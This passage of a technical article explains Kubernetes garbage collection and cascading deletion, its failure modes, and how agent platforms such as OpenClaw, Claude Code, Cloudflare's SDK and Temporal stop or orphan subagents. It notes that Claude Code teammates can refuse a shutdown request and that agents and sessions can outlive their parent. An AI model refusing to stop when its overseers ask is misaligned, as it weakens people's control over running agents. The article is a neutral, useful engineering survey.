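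A user who wants to remove the Deployment but keep the application running adds `--cascade=orphan` or sets `propagationPolicy` to "Orphan". The API server again sets a `deletionTimestamp` and keeps the Deployment in the database, this time with the `orphan` finalizer.

The garbage collector has a separate queue for owners in this state. A worker takes the Deployment from the queue, finds its dependents in the graph and removes the Deployment from their owner references. Here the only dependent is the ReplicaSet. The worker then clears the finalizer, and the API server removes the Deployment. The ReplicaSet now has no owner references, so the garbage collector does not delete it.

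This order is essential because if the Deployment disappeared while the ReplicaSet still had a reference to it, the garbage collector would treat the ReplicaSet as a leftover and delete it. The finalizer keeps the Deployment in place until the references are gone. If the garbage collector crashes partway through, it finds the finalizer when it restarts and continues removing the references.

In the original design, the worker also removes references to owners that no longer exist. Suppose a dependent has two owners, one already gone and the other now being deleted with orphaning. If the worker removed only the reference to the second owner, the dependent's only remaining reference would be to a missing owner, and the garbage collector would delete an object that the user had asked to keep.

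Orphaning affects only one level of the tree. The three Pods still have their references to the ReplicaSet, and the ReplicaSet controller still replaces any that fail. If the user later deletes the ReplicaSet in the usual way, Kubernetes deletes the Pods too. Kubernetes edits the references to the deleted owner and continues to obey all the others, although the 2021 Kubernetes article on finalizers summarises this mode as ignoring owner references.

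For a short time during this process, the Deployment still exists, and the ReplicaSet looks like a candidate for adoption because it has no manager and still matches the Deployment's selector. If the Deployment controller adopted it, the ReplicaSet would get a new reference to a Deployment that was about to be deleted. The garbage collector would then delete the ReplicaSet, followed by the Pods, although the user had asked to keep them. This is the main reason gmarek and enisoc forbid a controller to adopt anything for an owner that has a `deletionTimestamp`.

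As in foreground deletion, the API server reports success before the owner is gone. The Kubernetes 1.4 documentation gives the status code as 200 OK, while the current guide to finalizers gives 202 Accepted for any object that has finalizers. A program should not rely on the code alone. It can check the reply for a `deletionTimestamp`, which shows that the object still exists.

The table shows what happens to the example tree in each mode, assuming that the Deployment has no other finalizers.

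| | Background | Foreground | Orphaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| kubectl option | `--cascade=background`, or none | `--cascade=foreground` | `--cascade=orphan` |
| `propagationPolicy` | Background | Foreground | Orphan |
| Finalizer added to the Deployment | None | `foregroundDeletion` | `orphan` |
| Order of disappearance | Deployment, ReplicaSet, Pods | Pods, ReplicaSet, Deployment | Deployment only |
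| What an observer may see midway | No Deployment, but a ReplicaSet and working Pods | A Deployment and a ReplicaSet with deletion timestamps, and terminating Pods | A Deployment with a deletion timestamp, a ReplicaSet and working Pods |
| What a success reply proves | The Deployment has gone | The server has marked the Deployment for deletion | The server has marked the Deployment for deletion |
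| Sign that the work is finished | A search finds no ReplicaSet or Pods | The Deployment disappears | The Deployment disappears |

### Who chooses the mode

The person or program that sends the deletion request chooses the mode. An owner reference has no field for it, so whoever creates a dependent can't specify in advance that it should outlive its owner. The choice also applies to all of an owner's dependents. Temporal, a system for running long multi-step jobs, instead lets a parent job set a policy for each child when starting it.

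If the request doesn't specify a mode, the API server chooses one. According to Kubernetes' *DeleteOptions*, the choice depends on the finalizers already on the object and the default for its type. For the most common types, the default used to be orphaning. In version 1.4, deleting a ReplicaSet through the API without specifying a mode left its Pods running.

The reason was compatibility. Before Kubernetes had a garbage collector, deleting a ReplicationController through the API removed only that object. Programs depended on this, and gmarek and enisoc wanted to avoid a sudden change when an administrator upgraded the controller manager. They recommended that older controllers keep orphaning dependents by default, while new object types could use the general default of deleting them.

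The old default probably also explains why, before version 1.7, deleting a Deployment could remove its ReplicaSets but orphan their Pods. In background mode, the ReplicaSets' own default, which was to orphan, would have applied to the Pods. Foreground deletion avoided the problem because the garbage collector passes that mode down the tree.

*Core Workloads API GA* (Owens, 2018) describes the change made in version 1.9, which introduced a new version of the API, `apps/v1`. In `apps/v1`, deleting a Deployment, ReplicaSet, StatefulSet or DaemonSet also deletes its Pods by default. (A DaemonSet runs a copy of a Pod on every machine or a chosen set of them.) Owens expected few kubectl users to notice, because kubectl already reduced the number of Pods to zero before deleting one of these objects. The change mattered more to people whose programs called the API directly.

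According to older Kubernetes documentation, even after a cluster was upgraded to 1.9, requests through the earlier interface versions, `extensions/v1beta1`, `apps/v1beta1` and `apps/v1beta2`, still orphaned dependents unless they specified otherwise. Two programs using different versions could send otherwise identical requests to delete a Deployment on the same cluster, and one would stop the application while the other left it running. The ReplicationController had also orphaned its Pods by default, but the change that Owens describes did not cover it because it is not part of `apps/v1`.

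According to the 2021 article on finalizers, background deletion became the default for `--cascade` in kubectl 1.20. This seems to have mainly changed how users write the option, since earlier versions accepted only `true` or `false`, and the default, `true`, already deleted dependents.

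## Where the Kubernetes cascade falls short

Foreground deletion should remove an owner only after its dependents are gone. However, the garbage collector can wait only for dependents about which it has received notifications, and these may arrive late.

### Pods created during a deletion

Suppose a user creates a ReplicaSet that calls for one Pod, then changes their mind a moment later and deletes it in the foreground. Events can happen in this order:

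1. The ReplicaSet controller asks the API server to create the Pod. The server stores the Pod with an owner reference to the ReplicaSet.
2. The server receives the deletion request, sets the ReplicaSet's `deletionTimestamp` and adds the `foregroundDeletion` finalizer.
3. The server sends out notices of both changes. Notices about different types of object have no guaranteed order, and the garbage collector receives the one about the ReplicaSet first.
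4. The graph shows no dependents, so the garbage collector clears the finalizer and the API server removes the ReplicaSet. The deletion now looks complete, but the Pod is still running.
5. The notice about the Pod arrives. The Pod's owner isn't in the graph, so the garbage collector queues the Pod, confirms with the API server that the owner is gone and deletes the Pod.

The Kubernetes design document guarantees that missed dependents "will be deleted eventually", but it gives no time limit. The guarantee also requires the garbage collector to be running and able to receive notices about Pods.

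The design includes a partial safeguard. Each object has a generation number, which goes up when its desired state changes or someone marks it for deletion, and its controller records the latest generation it has observed. If that record is behind, the garbage collector puts the owner back in the queue to retry later. This gives the controller time to detect the deletion and stop creating Pods, but it doesn't help when the notice about an existing Pod is late.

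Orphaning deletion has the same race, with the opposite result. If the garbage collector misses a Pod, the Pod keeps its owner reference and the garbage collector later deletes it, even though the user asked to keep it. The developers considered waiting about a minute before orphaning, but this would have slowed every orphaning deletion without fully removing the race.

A user who needs to be certain that no Pods are left over can search for them by label after the owner disappears. An agent platform could avoid the race by withdrawing an orchestrator's permission to launch agents before it stops any of them.

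### Types the garbage collector cannot list

To build its graph, the garbage collector has to list the objects of every type it manages. This can fail for types that users add to a cluster. When developers change the format of such a type, they can provide a conversion webhook, a web service that translates stored objects between versions. If the webhook is down when the API server needs a translation, the server can't list the objects.

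If the garbage collector can't list one type of object, cleanup can stop across the cluster. In Red Hat's *[3.7] Deleted objects from webconsole marked with "foregroundDeletion" are never Garbage Collected*, Jordan Liggitt, a Kubernetes maintainer, explained in 2018 that the collector needed a complete graph before it would process any deletion involving related objects. On the affected cluster, an incorrect upgrade caused it to keep failing to list the objects that adjust the number of Pods to the load. The graph was therefore never complete, and objects of other types stayed in foreground deletion indefinitely.

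In *ReplicationController objects are not getting deleted when deleting the DeploymentConfig (DC)*, Pateriya (2021) reported the same problem on an OpenShift 4.8 cluster. A customer deleted a DeploymentConfig, OpenShift's older equivalent of a Deployment, but its ReplicationControllers remained. The logs showed that the garbage collector could not list DevWorkspaces, an unrelated type for development environments, because the service behind their webhook no longer existed. A Red Hat engineer advised removing the DevWorkspace type definition.

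Ordinary uninstallation of an operator can break garbage collection. A Kubernetes operator is a controller that installs and manages a particular application. Red Hat's *Uninstalling an operator that uses conversion webhooks breaks garbage collection* describes what happens when someone removes the DevWorkspace operator through OpenShift's web interface. This removes the program that answers the webhook but leaves the type definitions that point to it. Avoiding the problem took a long manual procedure.

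Gardener's *Fix Problematic Conversion Webhooks* describes a case in which failed cleanup blocks the change that would fix it. Gardener runs many Kubernetes clusters, and its central components reach each cluster's webhooks through a private network connection. When a user switches a cluster to a more fault-tolerant setup, Gardener replaces the Deployments that provide this connection with StatefulSets. Taking down the old Deployments breaks the connection, so the webhooks become unreachable and garbage collection fails. The replacement is then stuck until an administrator steps in. Gardener's remedy is to convert all stored objects to the newest version in advance, so that listing them needs no webhook, and it provides a script to find the types at risk.

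According to the current Kubernetes guide to garbage collection, when the garbage collector can't list a type of object, objects of that type may be missing from its cache. An owner in foreground deletion doesn't wait for these objects, so it can be deleted while they remain. The garbage collector can't clean them up until it can list their type again.

A platform that ran agents on several services would face the same choice whenever one service failed to respond. It could delay the whole shutdown, or finish without knowing whether it had stopped everything.

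### Finalizers that nothing clears

If the controller responsible for a finalizer is down, deletions wait until it is back, according to a guide to writing Kubernetes controllers in Rust. If an administrator has uninstalled the controller, the deletions wait indefinitely. An owner in foreground deletion may also wait if one of its dependents is stuck.

An uncleared finalizer can also hold up other components. The designers of foreground deletion expected one on a Pod to block the StatefulSet controller. The controller that empties a namespace before removing it already had trouble with finalizers, and deleting a namespace could time out even after developers made the controller retry every 15 seconds.

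The garbage collector's own finalizer can also get stuck. Red Hat's *Custom Resource is stuck if deleted repeatedly with PropagationPolicy Foreground* shows how to reproduce this. A user requests foreground deletion of an object that also has another controller's finalizer. The garbage collector finishes its work and removes its own finalizer, `foregroundDeletion`, but a second foreground request adds it back. Once the other controller's finalizer is gone, the garbage collector does not remove its own again, so the object stays. An engineer reproduced the fault in August 2019 and proposed a fix.

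The safest remedy is to get the responsible controller running again. People with the right permissions can also delete the finalizer by hand, which usually removes the object at once. The Kubernetes project advises against this unless the person understands the finalizer's purpose and has done the cleanup another way.

The risk of removing a finalizer depends on which one it is. Removing one that protects a rented cloud disk deletes the cluster's entry for the disk but leaves the disk itself, which the provider keeps billing for. Removing `foregroundDeletion` is less serious. The owner disappears early, but the garbage collector still deletes the remaining dependents. Removing `orphan` too soon does the most damage, because the garbage collector then deletes the objects the user wanted to keep.

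### Objects that own each other

Suppose objects A and B list each other as owners. An object can't list the UID of something that doesn't exist yet, so at least one of these references must have been added after its object was created.

When two objects, A and B, own each other and a user deletes A in the foreground, A waits for its dependent, B, to be deleted. The garbage collector deletes B in the foreground too, so B waits for A, and neither can be deleted first.

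To break the circle, the designers proposed that a worker processing an object remove its foreground finalizer if all the object's owners have that finalizer too. Kubernetes could then delete A, followed by B.

The test can wrongly identify an ordinary tree as a circle. If a user deletes a ReplicaSet in the foreground and then deletes its Deployment the same way, both have the finalizer. The worker then clears the ReplicaSet's finalizer, and the ReplicaSet and the Deployment can disappear while Pods are still running. The garbage collector deletes those Pods later, but the user has already received a false signal that the cleanup is finished. The designers expected users not to send requests in that order. Taken literally, though, the test would also give the wrong result in a normal foreground deletion, because the garbage collector adds the same finalizer to the ReplicaSet while the Deployment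 still has one.

By 2019 the garbage collector used a different test, as shown in the code Yu (2019) quoted in *Garbage collector behavior on invalid ownerReferences for existing uids across namespaces*. When the garbage collector is about to delete an object and finds that one of the object's dependents is already in foreground deletion, it edits the object's owner references so that they no longer block the owner's deletion. In the example, A would stop waiting for B.

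Circular ownership can also leave objects behind without a deadlock. Suppose A and B own each other, and C also owns A. If someone deletes C, the garbage collector keeps A because B still exists, and keeps B because A does. The design document treats all circular ownership as user error. A record of agents can't contain a circle if it sets each agent's parent at launch and never changes it.

### Owners in another namespace

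An owner reference doesn't record a namespace, so the garbage collector looks for a namespaced owner in the dependent's own namespace. A cluster-scoped object has no namespace, so its owners must be cluster-scoped too.

The API server accepts references that break these rules. Since version 1.20, the result has depended on the dependent:

- If the dependent is in one namespace and its owner is in another, the garbage collector treats the owner as absent. Unless the dependent has another owner that exists, the garbage collector deletes it, even though the real owner is still there.
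- If the dependent belongs to the whole cluster and its owner is in a namespace, the garbage collector can't work out where to look. It never deletes the dependent, even after the owner is gone.

Before version 1.20, the outcome was less predictable. One team, mostly new to writing operators, found that namespaces it created sometimes disappeared, even though its operator's code contained no delete requests. This happened rarely, so the team put off investigating. An engineer eventually increased the logging on the API server, searched for namespace deletions and found that they came from the garbage collector.

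The team had given each namespace an owner reference to one of the team's own objects. The reference was invalid because a namespace belongs to the whole cluster and can't be owned by an object inside a namespace. It had seemed to work, because deleting the object also deleted its namespaces, which made uninstalling easy. But when the controller manager restarted, as it occasionally did on an overloaded machine, the garbage collector rebuilt its graph and deleted the namespaces while their owner still existed. The documentation did not mention the rule until February 2019, after the team had written this code. On Kubernetes 1.20 or later, the same mistake would instead cause uninstalling to leave the namespaces behind.

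An invalid owner reference could also cause the garbage collector to delete other objects whose references were valid. In the discussion that Yu joined, Michael Morello described a user who had copied some objects to another namespace without changing their owner references. When the controller manager restarted, the garbage collector deleted storage claims in the original namespace. Morello suspected that the cause was the collector's cache of absent owners, which identified owners only by UID, on the assumption that an absent owner could never come back. If the collector searched for an existing owner in the wrong namespace, it could record that owner as absent and then delete its legitimate dependents.

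Another participant, Ben Browning, saw this as a security risk because someone with permission only to view an object could create a carefully chosen invalid reference and wait for the garbage collector to delete things they had no right to delete. Liggitt replied that a reference does not cause the owner itself to be deleted, but agreed that the fault was important to fix.

Robson (2020), in *DaemonSet with existing owner garbage collected*, reported a similar deletion on an OpenShift cluster. The DaemonSet belonged to Trident, a program that connects Pods to their storage. On 19 October, the garbage collector logged that the DaemonSet had an existing owner and would stay. Four minutes later it deleted the DaemonSet, although the owner had not changed. Just before the deletion, the log showed the owner with a blank namespace. Pods lost their connection to storage but did not lose any data.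 A Red Hat engineer thought the cause was similar to the faults Kubernetes developers were already fixing.

Users asked why the API server could not reject invalid references. Daniel Smith, a Kubernetes developer, explained that the owner might be on a different API server that the first one had no information about. The developers changed the garbage collector instead. Liggitt had suggested identifying an absent owner by its namespace and type as well as its UID. The developers postponed the fix from version 1.17 because it was too risky so late in that release, and they included it in 1.20. Since then, the garbage collector has also issued an `OwnerRefInvalidNamespace` warning when it finds an invalid reference, and administrators can search for these warnings with kubectl.

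Developers can comply with the rule by placing the owner and dependent in the same namespace or by choosing an owner that belongs to the whole cluster. When neither is practical, they have to write their own cascade. *ADR-060* records this decision for an operator that manages Keycloak, a login system. A Keycloak installation contains realms, which are separate groups of users, and each realm has clients, the applications those users log in to. The Kubernetes objects for realms and clients can be in different namespaces from the installation, so owner references would not work.

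The operator therefore searches for the dependent objects and deletes them itself. Finalizers keep each parent in place until the cleanup is finished. The operator removes the children's finalizers before deleting the children, because the parent's cleanup has already done the work of those finalizers and waiting for it again could cause a deadlock. The developers rejected having the operator refuse to delete a parent that still had children, because users would have to delete each level by hand and wait in between. Their cascade covers only the object types they have written code for and stops when the operator stops, much like the cleanup code that kubectl once contained.

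### Deleted Pods that keep running

Deleting an object removes an entry from a database. For a Pod, the kubelet also has to stop the containers. It sends them a termination signal, then kills any that are still running when the grace period ends. The grace period is 30 seconds by default, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*. If a container has a preStop hook, a task to carry out before shutdown, the kubelet runs it before sending the signal. The hook's running time counts towards the grace period, and if the hook is still running when that period ends, the kubelet allows two more seconds.

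The termination signal goes only to the main process in each container, but the forced kill also reaches any helper processes still running there. Containers keep running while the kubelet is down, and if it restarts partway through termination, it begins again with the full grace period.

In an ordinary deletion, the API server only marks the Pod, and the kubelet must then kill it and remove its entry from the database. If a machine loses its network connection, its containers may keep running, and Kubernetes can't stop them. After a timeout, the Pods appear as "Terminating" or "Unknown" but stay in the database. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, a Pod in this state is removed only if the kubelet reconnects, kills the Pod and removes its entry; a person or controller deletes the Node object that represents the machine; or a user forces the Pod's deletion.

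A forced deletion, `kubectl delete pods <pod> --grace-period=0 --force`, makes the API server remove the Pod's entry immediately, without waiting for confirmation from the kubelet. The kubelet on a working machine then stops the containers after a short delay, but on an unreachable machine it doesn't receive the instruction, so the containers may keep running indefinitely. SysEleven, a hosting company, gives customers a command for clearing all the Pods from a broken machine and warns that their containers will still be running there. It adds that this is unlikely to matter because the machine will be deleted.

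Forcing the deletion of a Pod in a StatefulSet can cause data loss. Suppose one copy of a database runs in a Pod named db-0 on a machine that has lost contact with the API server. A forced deletion frees the name, and the StatefulSet controller creates a new db-0 elsewhere. If the old copy can still reach the other copies, two programs now act as the same member of the group. In Kubernetes, a user who forces the deletion is asserting that the old Pod will never contact the others again.

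The recommended remedy depends on what happened to the machine. If it is confirmed dead, an administrator can delete its Node object. If only the network has failed, they should repair the connection and let the kubelet finish the deletion. Deleting the Node object of a machine that is only cut off has much the same risk as a forced deletion, because Kubernetes removes the entries of Pods assigned to a Node that no longer exists.

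If an agent platform deleted a subagent's entry whenever its machine stopped responding, the platform would lose track of an agent that might still be working.

### Resources outside the cluster

A program may create things that remain after it stops, such as a disk or database at a cloud provider. The garbage collector can't list these through the API server, so it can't delete them. The Rust guide recommends owner references for dependents inside Kubernetes and finalizers for anything outside it.

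For a cloud disk, a developer would define a type of object to represent the disk and write a controller for it. The controller adds a finalizer to the object before it creates the disk. If it created the disk first, a crash between the two steps could leave the object without a finalizer to protect it. When someone deletes the object, the controller tells the provider to delete the disk, checks that the disk is gone, and then removes the finalizer.

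Owner references and finalizers can work together. If a Deployment owns the object that represents the disk, deleting the Deployment makes the garbage collector delete that object, and the object's finalizer then triggers the removal of the disk. In foreground mode, with `blockOwnerDeletion` set to true, the Deployment normally stays visible until the disk is gone.

Cleaning up an outside resource, such as a cloud provider's disk, depends on a running controller with valid credentials for the provider. Otherwise the Kubernetes object stays in the database, which at least shows that the disk may need cleaning up. Kubernetes also can't watch an outside resource as it watches its own objects, so it isn't notified if somebody changes or deletes the disk directly.

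Finalizers don't cover resources that a program creates on its own. If code inside a Pod rents a disk directly from the provider, the cluster has no object for the disk and nowhere to put a finalizer. Agents often work this way, since they can run commands and call outside services. Stopping such an agent would not cancel a job it had already started elsewhere.

### Leftovers and unwanted deletions

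Most of these failures leave something running or stored, but several can also delete objects that someone needs.

| Failure | What it can leave behind | What it can delete by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent created during a deletion | A Pod that runs for a while after its owner disappears | A Pod that the user chose to orphan |
| Type that the garbage collector can't list | Dependents of that type, or leftovers across the cluster | |
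| Finalizer that nothing clears | An object stuck in deletion, or an outside resource if someone removes the finalizer by hand | Orphaned dependents, if someone removes `orphan` too soon |
| Circular ownership | Objects that keep each other in place, or Pods that outlast a false completion signal | |
| Owner in the wrong namespace | A cluster-wide dependent | A namespaced dependent and, before version 1.20, other objects with the same owner |
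| Unreachable machine | Containers with no entry in the database | Data, if a replacement runs alongside the original |
| Resource outside the cluster | A disk, database or job at another provider | |

Most of the unwanted deletions happen because the garbage collector treats a missing or misplaced owner as proof that nobody needs the dependent. A controller can often replace a deleted Pod, as Trident's operator replaced its DaemonSet within seconds. An agent deleted halfway through a task may be harder to replace, because a new copy might not have the first one's work.

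## What agent platforms do when a parent agent stops

An agent can stop because someone stops it, it finishes its work, or the program running it crashes. The Kubernetes garbage collector checks only whether an owner still exists, but agent platforms often treat these three cases differently. In OpenClaw, for example, stopping an orchestrator also cancels its subagents, but they keep running if the orchestrator finishes its work.

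OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. Anthropic's Claude Code can run several agents at once as subagents, agent teams or background sessions. Cloudflare's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents that run on Cloudflare's servers. Developers also run agents on more general systems, such as Temporal, a workflow engine whose jobs can continue after a crash. Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project that provides isolated containers for agents and other programs.

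### Records of who launched whom

OpenClaw runs its agents through a central program called the Gateway. Each agent works in a session, which holds its conversation. When an agent launches a subagent, the Gateway opens a new session for it and keeps a record of the run in a database on disk. In February 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-Agents*, the address of a nested subagent's session contained its parent's identifier. OpenClaw has since switched to flat addresses for nested subagents and stores their ancestry separately, according to *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

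A new session can take over an old session's address, much as a new Kubernetes object can take over an old one's name. Each new record therefore includes the original session's identity, which serves the same purpose as a Kubernetes UID. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* (October 2026 version) describes what happens when a user tries to stop a subagent whose address now belongs to a different session. The Gateway reports that it found the run but did not kill it, and it leaves the new session alone. If an older record contains no session identity, the Gateway cancels only the task named in the record and does not interrupt any session.

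Cloudflare records the link between a parent agent and its subagent on both sides. According to Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, every agent has its own database, and the parent's database contains a registry of its subagents. Each subagent also has a `parentPath` that lists all its ancestors from the top of the tree down, whereas a Kubernetes owner reference identifies only the immediate owner.

Claude Code keeps its records in files on the user's machine. One file lists the running background sessions, and another lists the members of a team. Claude Code keeps the transcripts of ordinary subagents in a folder belonging to the session they worked in.

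### How large the trees can grow

In February 2026, OpenClaw's subagents could not launch subagents of their own unless the user raised `maxSpawnDepth` from its default of 1. OpenClaw recommended a depth of 2 for most purposes. By September the default had risen to 5, which is also the maximum.

Each session can have five active children by default. At depth 1, a main agent could therefore have five descendants at a time, and at depth 2 it could have 30. At depth 5 the limit is much higher:

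5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

Until September, only eight of these subagents could have run at once by default, because all subagents shared one queue, according to an earlier version of the same OpenClaw page. By late October, every session that launches subagents had its own queue with a limit of eight. A session can have only five active children, so that limit no longer restricts ordinary subagents under the default settings. OpenClaw's guide to nested subagents describes the eight as a global limit, but according to the October page, the limits don't apply to the Gateway as a whole. A computer would probably run out of memory, or the agents would become too expensive for its owner, long before 3,905 were running.

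Claude Code has tighter limits. According to Anthropic's subagent guide, as of late November 2026, subagents can nest three layers below the main conversation, and launching another fails when 20 are already running in the session. The total can still go above 20, for example when a finished subagent is resumed, because that does not count as a launch.

### Stopping a tree on purpose

When an OpenClaw user sends `/stop` in a chat, the Gateway ends that session's current work, clears its queue, and cancels its active subagents and their descendants. Subagents still waiting for a place in the queue don't start. A program can also stop a single run, which cancels that run's descendants without affecting the session's other work.

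`chat.abort` cascades to subagents if the request includes a run ID. Without an ID, it stops only the parent, though a developer might expect leaving out the ID to stop more agents.

OpenClaw's stop also ends some of the helper processes that other tools have left behind. It kills ordinary shell commands that the subagents started, even if the subagent has already finished. Commands that an agent started with `background: true` keep running.

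If OpenClaw can't cancel every subagent, it returns an error, and `/stop` reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. When a user resets a conversation, the Gateway first cancels the unfinished subagents. If any cancellation fails, it reports the failure and keeps the conversation so the user can inspect the remaining tasks and try again.

When a subagent's launch fails partway through, OpenClaw may be unable to confirm whether the subagent is running. If the first attempt to cancel the launch also fails, the Gateway tries at most once more. If it still can't confirm that the subagent has stopped, it logs a warning and keeps counting the subagent towards its parent's limit of five, which temporarily leaves the parent with one fewer place for other subagents.

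Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, rely more on cooperation. One session, the lead, launches other Claude Code sessions as teammates, which can message one another and share a task list. To shut down a teammate, the lead sends it a request. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the teammate can approve the request and exit, or refuse and explain why. A teammate that approves still finishes its current step first, which can take time.

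A shutdown request can also fail to reach a teammate. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that decides which actions need no human approval also checks messages between agents, and it can block the request. If a teammate runs inside the lead's own process, the user can stop it more directly by selecting it on the screen and pressing `x`.

Letting a teammate refuse to stop can be useful, since it may be halfway through a change and stopping then would leave the code broken. But a lead that can only request a shutdown cannot guarantee that its teammates will stop.

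Whether Claude can restart an ordinary Claude Code subagent depends on who stopped it. If Claude stopped the subagent, Claude can restart it by sending it a message. If the user stopped it, Claude Code rejects the message and returns a notice that the agent was cancelled, but the user can still resume it by typing into its transcript. This keeps Claude from undoing the user's decision by accident, although it does not prevent Claude from launching a new subagent for the same task.

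In Cloudflare's SDK, a parent can abort or delete a subagent, and both actions also apply to the subagent's descendants. Aborting stops the subagent immediately but keeps its data. If the parent's code later asks for a subagent of the same type and name, the old one restarts. Deleting also erases the data, so the same request creates a new subagent with an empty database. Neither function returns a value that would confirm the result.

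Cloudflare's cascading deletion doesn't cover Workflows, the long-running background jobs that subagents can start. A parent can't automatically list or control the Workflows its subagents started. Each subagent keeps the list of its jobs in its own database, which is erased when the subagent is deleted, so a developer who wants to stop the jobs should do so before deleting the subagent.

Restate, another workflow engine, shows how an orchestrator can wait for a confirmed stop. In its example, a user sends a new message while an agent is still working on the previous one. The orchestrator sends the running task a cancellation signal, waits until it finishes cleaning up, and then starts the replacement. The two tasks therefore never run at the same time, but a slow cleanup delays the new work.

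### When the parent finishes first

An OpenClaw subagent keeps running if its parent completes its work, pauses to wait for results or reaches its time limit. When the subagent finishes, the Gateway delivers the result to the parent's session, even if the parent's turn (one round of an agent's work, usually in response to a message) has ended. If the Gateway can't deliver the result, it keeps trying for up to seven days.

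Claude Code usually keeps a parent agent running until the agents it launched have finished. In an interactive terminal session, a subagent that launches background subagents waits for their results before it finishes. When a script runs Claude Code without a person at the terminal, a subagent waits only for the subagents it launched in the foreground. A background subagent may outlast its parent, in which case it reports to the main conversation.

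In Cloudflare's Agents SDK, the developer decides for each run whether the parent waits for its subagent. By default, a parent waits for a subagent it has called as a tool. A release on 26 June 2026 added detached runs, which continue after the parent's turn ends. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026) contrasts detached runs with subagents that the system would abandon at the end of the turn.

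A detached run does not inherit the cancellation signal of the turn that started it. To stop one, the developer's code has to cancel it by its run ID. Cloudflare's guide, updated in August 2026, describes two time limits for runs that the code doesn't cancel. By default, the parent shuts down a detached run after 24 hours. It gives up sooner if a subagent has reported progress at least once and then reports nothing more for an hour. Developers can change both limits.

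Temporal also lets developers choose for each child, and it applies their choice to every kind of ending. A workflow is a job written as code, and it can start other workflows as children. When the parent's code starts a child, it can set one of three policies, listed in Temporal's *Parent Close Policy*:

- **Terminate** ends the child by force when the parent closes. This is the default.
- **Request Cancel** sends the child a cancellation request, which gives it a chance to clean up.
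- **Abandon** leaves the child running.

Suppose an orchestrator starts three children. One searches for material that only the orchestrator needs, another has rented a server that it must return, and the third sends a report to customers. The developer might choose Terminate for the search, Request Cancel for the server and Abandon for the report. In Kubernetes, the user who deletes the orchestrator would make a single choice for all three children, and may know little about them.

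The policy takes effect whenever the parent closes, whether it succeeded, failed or timed out, according to an answer in the Temporal forum thread *Parent and child workflow close policy*. By default, Temporal terminates any children still running when an orchestrator finishes successfully. In OpenClaw, the same children would keep running. A developer who forgets about the setting risks losing work in Temporal and accumulating leftover agents in OpenClaw.

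A Temporal parent can also cancel a child while both are running. The `WaitForCancellation` setting determines whether the parent's call returns immediately or only after the child has ended. A parent that has closed can't wait, so something else has to confirm that its children have stopped.

### Recovery after a crash

After the Gateway restarts, OpenClaw resumes interrupted subagents in their existing sessions. It does not resume subagents that a user explicitly stopped. Each resumed subagent first checks any action whose outcome is uncertain, because a command running during the crash may already have taken effect.

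Before resuming a subagent, the Gateway also checks that the person who authorised the work still has permission. It saves evidence of who that was, without any passwords, and compares it with the current access rules. If the person has lost access or a shared password has changed, the subagent doesn't resume, but its partial results remain available.

A subagent that crashes the Gateway could crash it again each time it resumes. In September, OpenClaw handled this by not automatically resuming a subagent after several recoveries in quick succession.

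A crash can also leave a subagent's run with no recorded end. If OpenClaw can't verify that anything is executing the run, it stops counting the run as active after two hours or after the run's own time limit plus a short grace period, whichever is longer.

According to Cloudflare's *Agent tools*, until June 2026 a parent agent that restarted could mark a subagent as interrupted when the subagent was still running. This could happen whenever a developer deployed a new version of the program. Since the June release, the parent reconnects to the running subagent and follows it until it finishes.

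If the subagent makes no progress for two minutes after the parent reconnects, the parent stops waiting and reports a failure. By default, it leaves the subagent running and records this in the report's `childStillRunning` field. The parent's code can then request the same run again. Because the request contains the original run ID, the parent reconnects to the existing subagent instead of starting a duplicate. A developer can also set a maximum waiting time, after which the parent shuts the subagent down.

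Teams in Claude Code don't recover as well. If a user resumes a session that had teammates running inside its process, the teammates don't come back, and the lead may try to message agents that no longer exist. Anthropic advises telling the lead to launch new teammates.

Teammates can also run in separate panes of tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open in the background. A tmux session may keep running after the Claude Code session ends. When the session ends, Claude Code deletes the team's configuration file, which contains the tmux pane identifiers. The user then has to list all tmux sessions and work out which one to close.

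### Sessions that outlive the terminal

A Claude Code session normally ends when the user closes its terminal. Background sessions, described in Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, continue because a separate program called the supervisor runs them. They stop if the computer shuts down.

Users can also move an existing session to the background. Claude Code starts a new process, which loads the saved conversation and takes over the old process's work, including shell commands and background subagents. A subagent can move only if everything it started can move too. Monitors, which watch for events while Claude does other things, can't move. If a subagent has started a monitor, Claude Code asks the user to confirm before stopping both.

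The supervisor restarts a session's process if it exits unexpectedly. It also stops the process of a session that has been finished and unattended for about an hour, and starts a new process when the user returns. Background subagents that Claude started carry over to the new process, but monitors do not, nor do shell commands that a subagent started.

A user can therefore end a session's process without ending the work it started. Deleting the session stops everything it carried over. Users who want the work to end with the process can set the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BG_EXIT_HANDOFF` in advance.

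The supervisor is the parent of its sessions, and Anthropic lets users choose whether they stop with it. The command `claude daemon stop --any` stops the supervisor and all its sessions. Adding `--keep-workers` leaves the sessions running, and the next supervisor finds them through the list on disk and reconnects. This resembles the choice between cascading and orphaning deletion in Kubernetes, except that the sessions soon get a new supervisor.

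### Deadlines in Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox can stop an agent without a record of what launched it. A Sandbox is a Kubernetes object that describes a single Pod with a stable name and optional storage that survives restarts. Its creator can set a `shutdownTime`. If the shutdown policy is "Delete", Kubernetes deletes the sandbox and its associated resources at that time, according to Agent Sandbox's guide to shutdown times. The deadline applies whether or not the orchestrator still exists, so it stops orphaned agents, but it also stops agents that are still doing useful work unless someone moves the deadline.

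A second setting, `ttlSecondsAfterFinished`, deletes a sandbox a certain time after its work has finished. This timer starts only when the Pod has finished, and whether a Pod ever finishes depends on its restart policy:

- With **Never**, a container that exits stays stopped. The timer starts and the cleanup works.
- With **OnFailure**, Kubernetes restarts the container after an error. The timer starts only if the program exits cleanly, so a program that keeps crashing is never cleaned up this way.
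- With **Always**, Kubernetes restarts the container whenever it exits, and the timer never starts.

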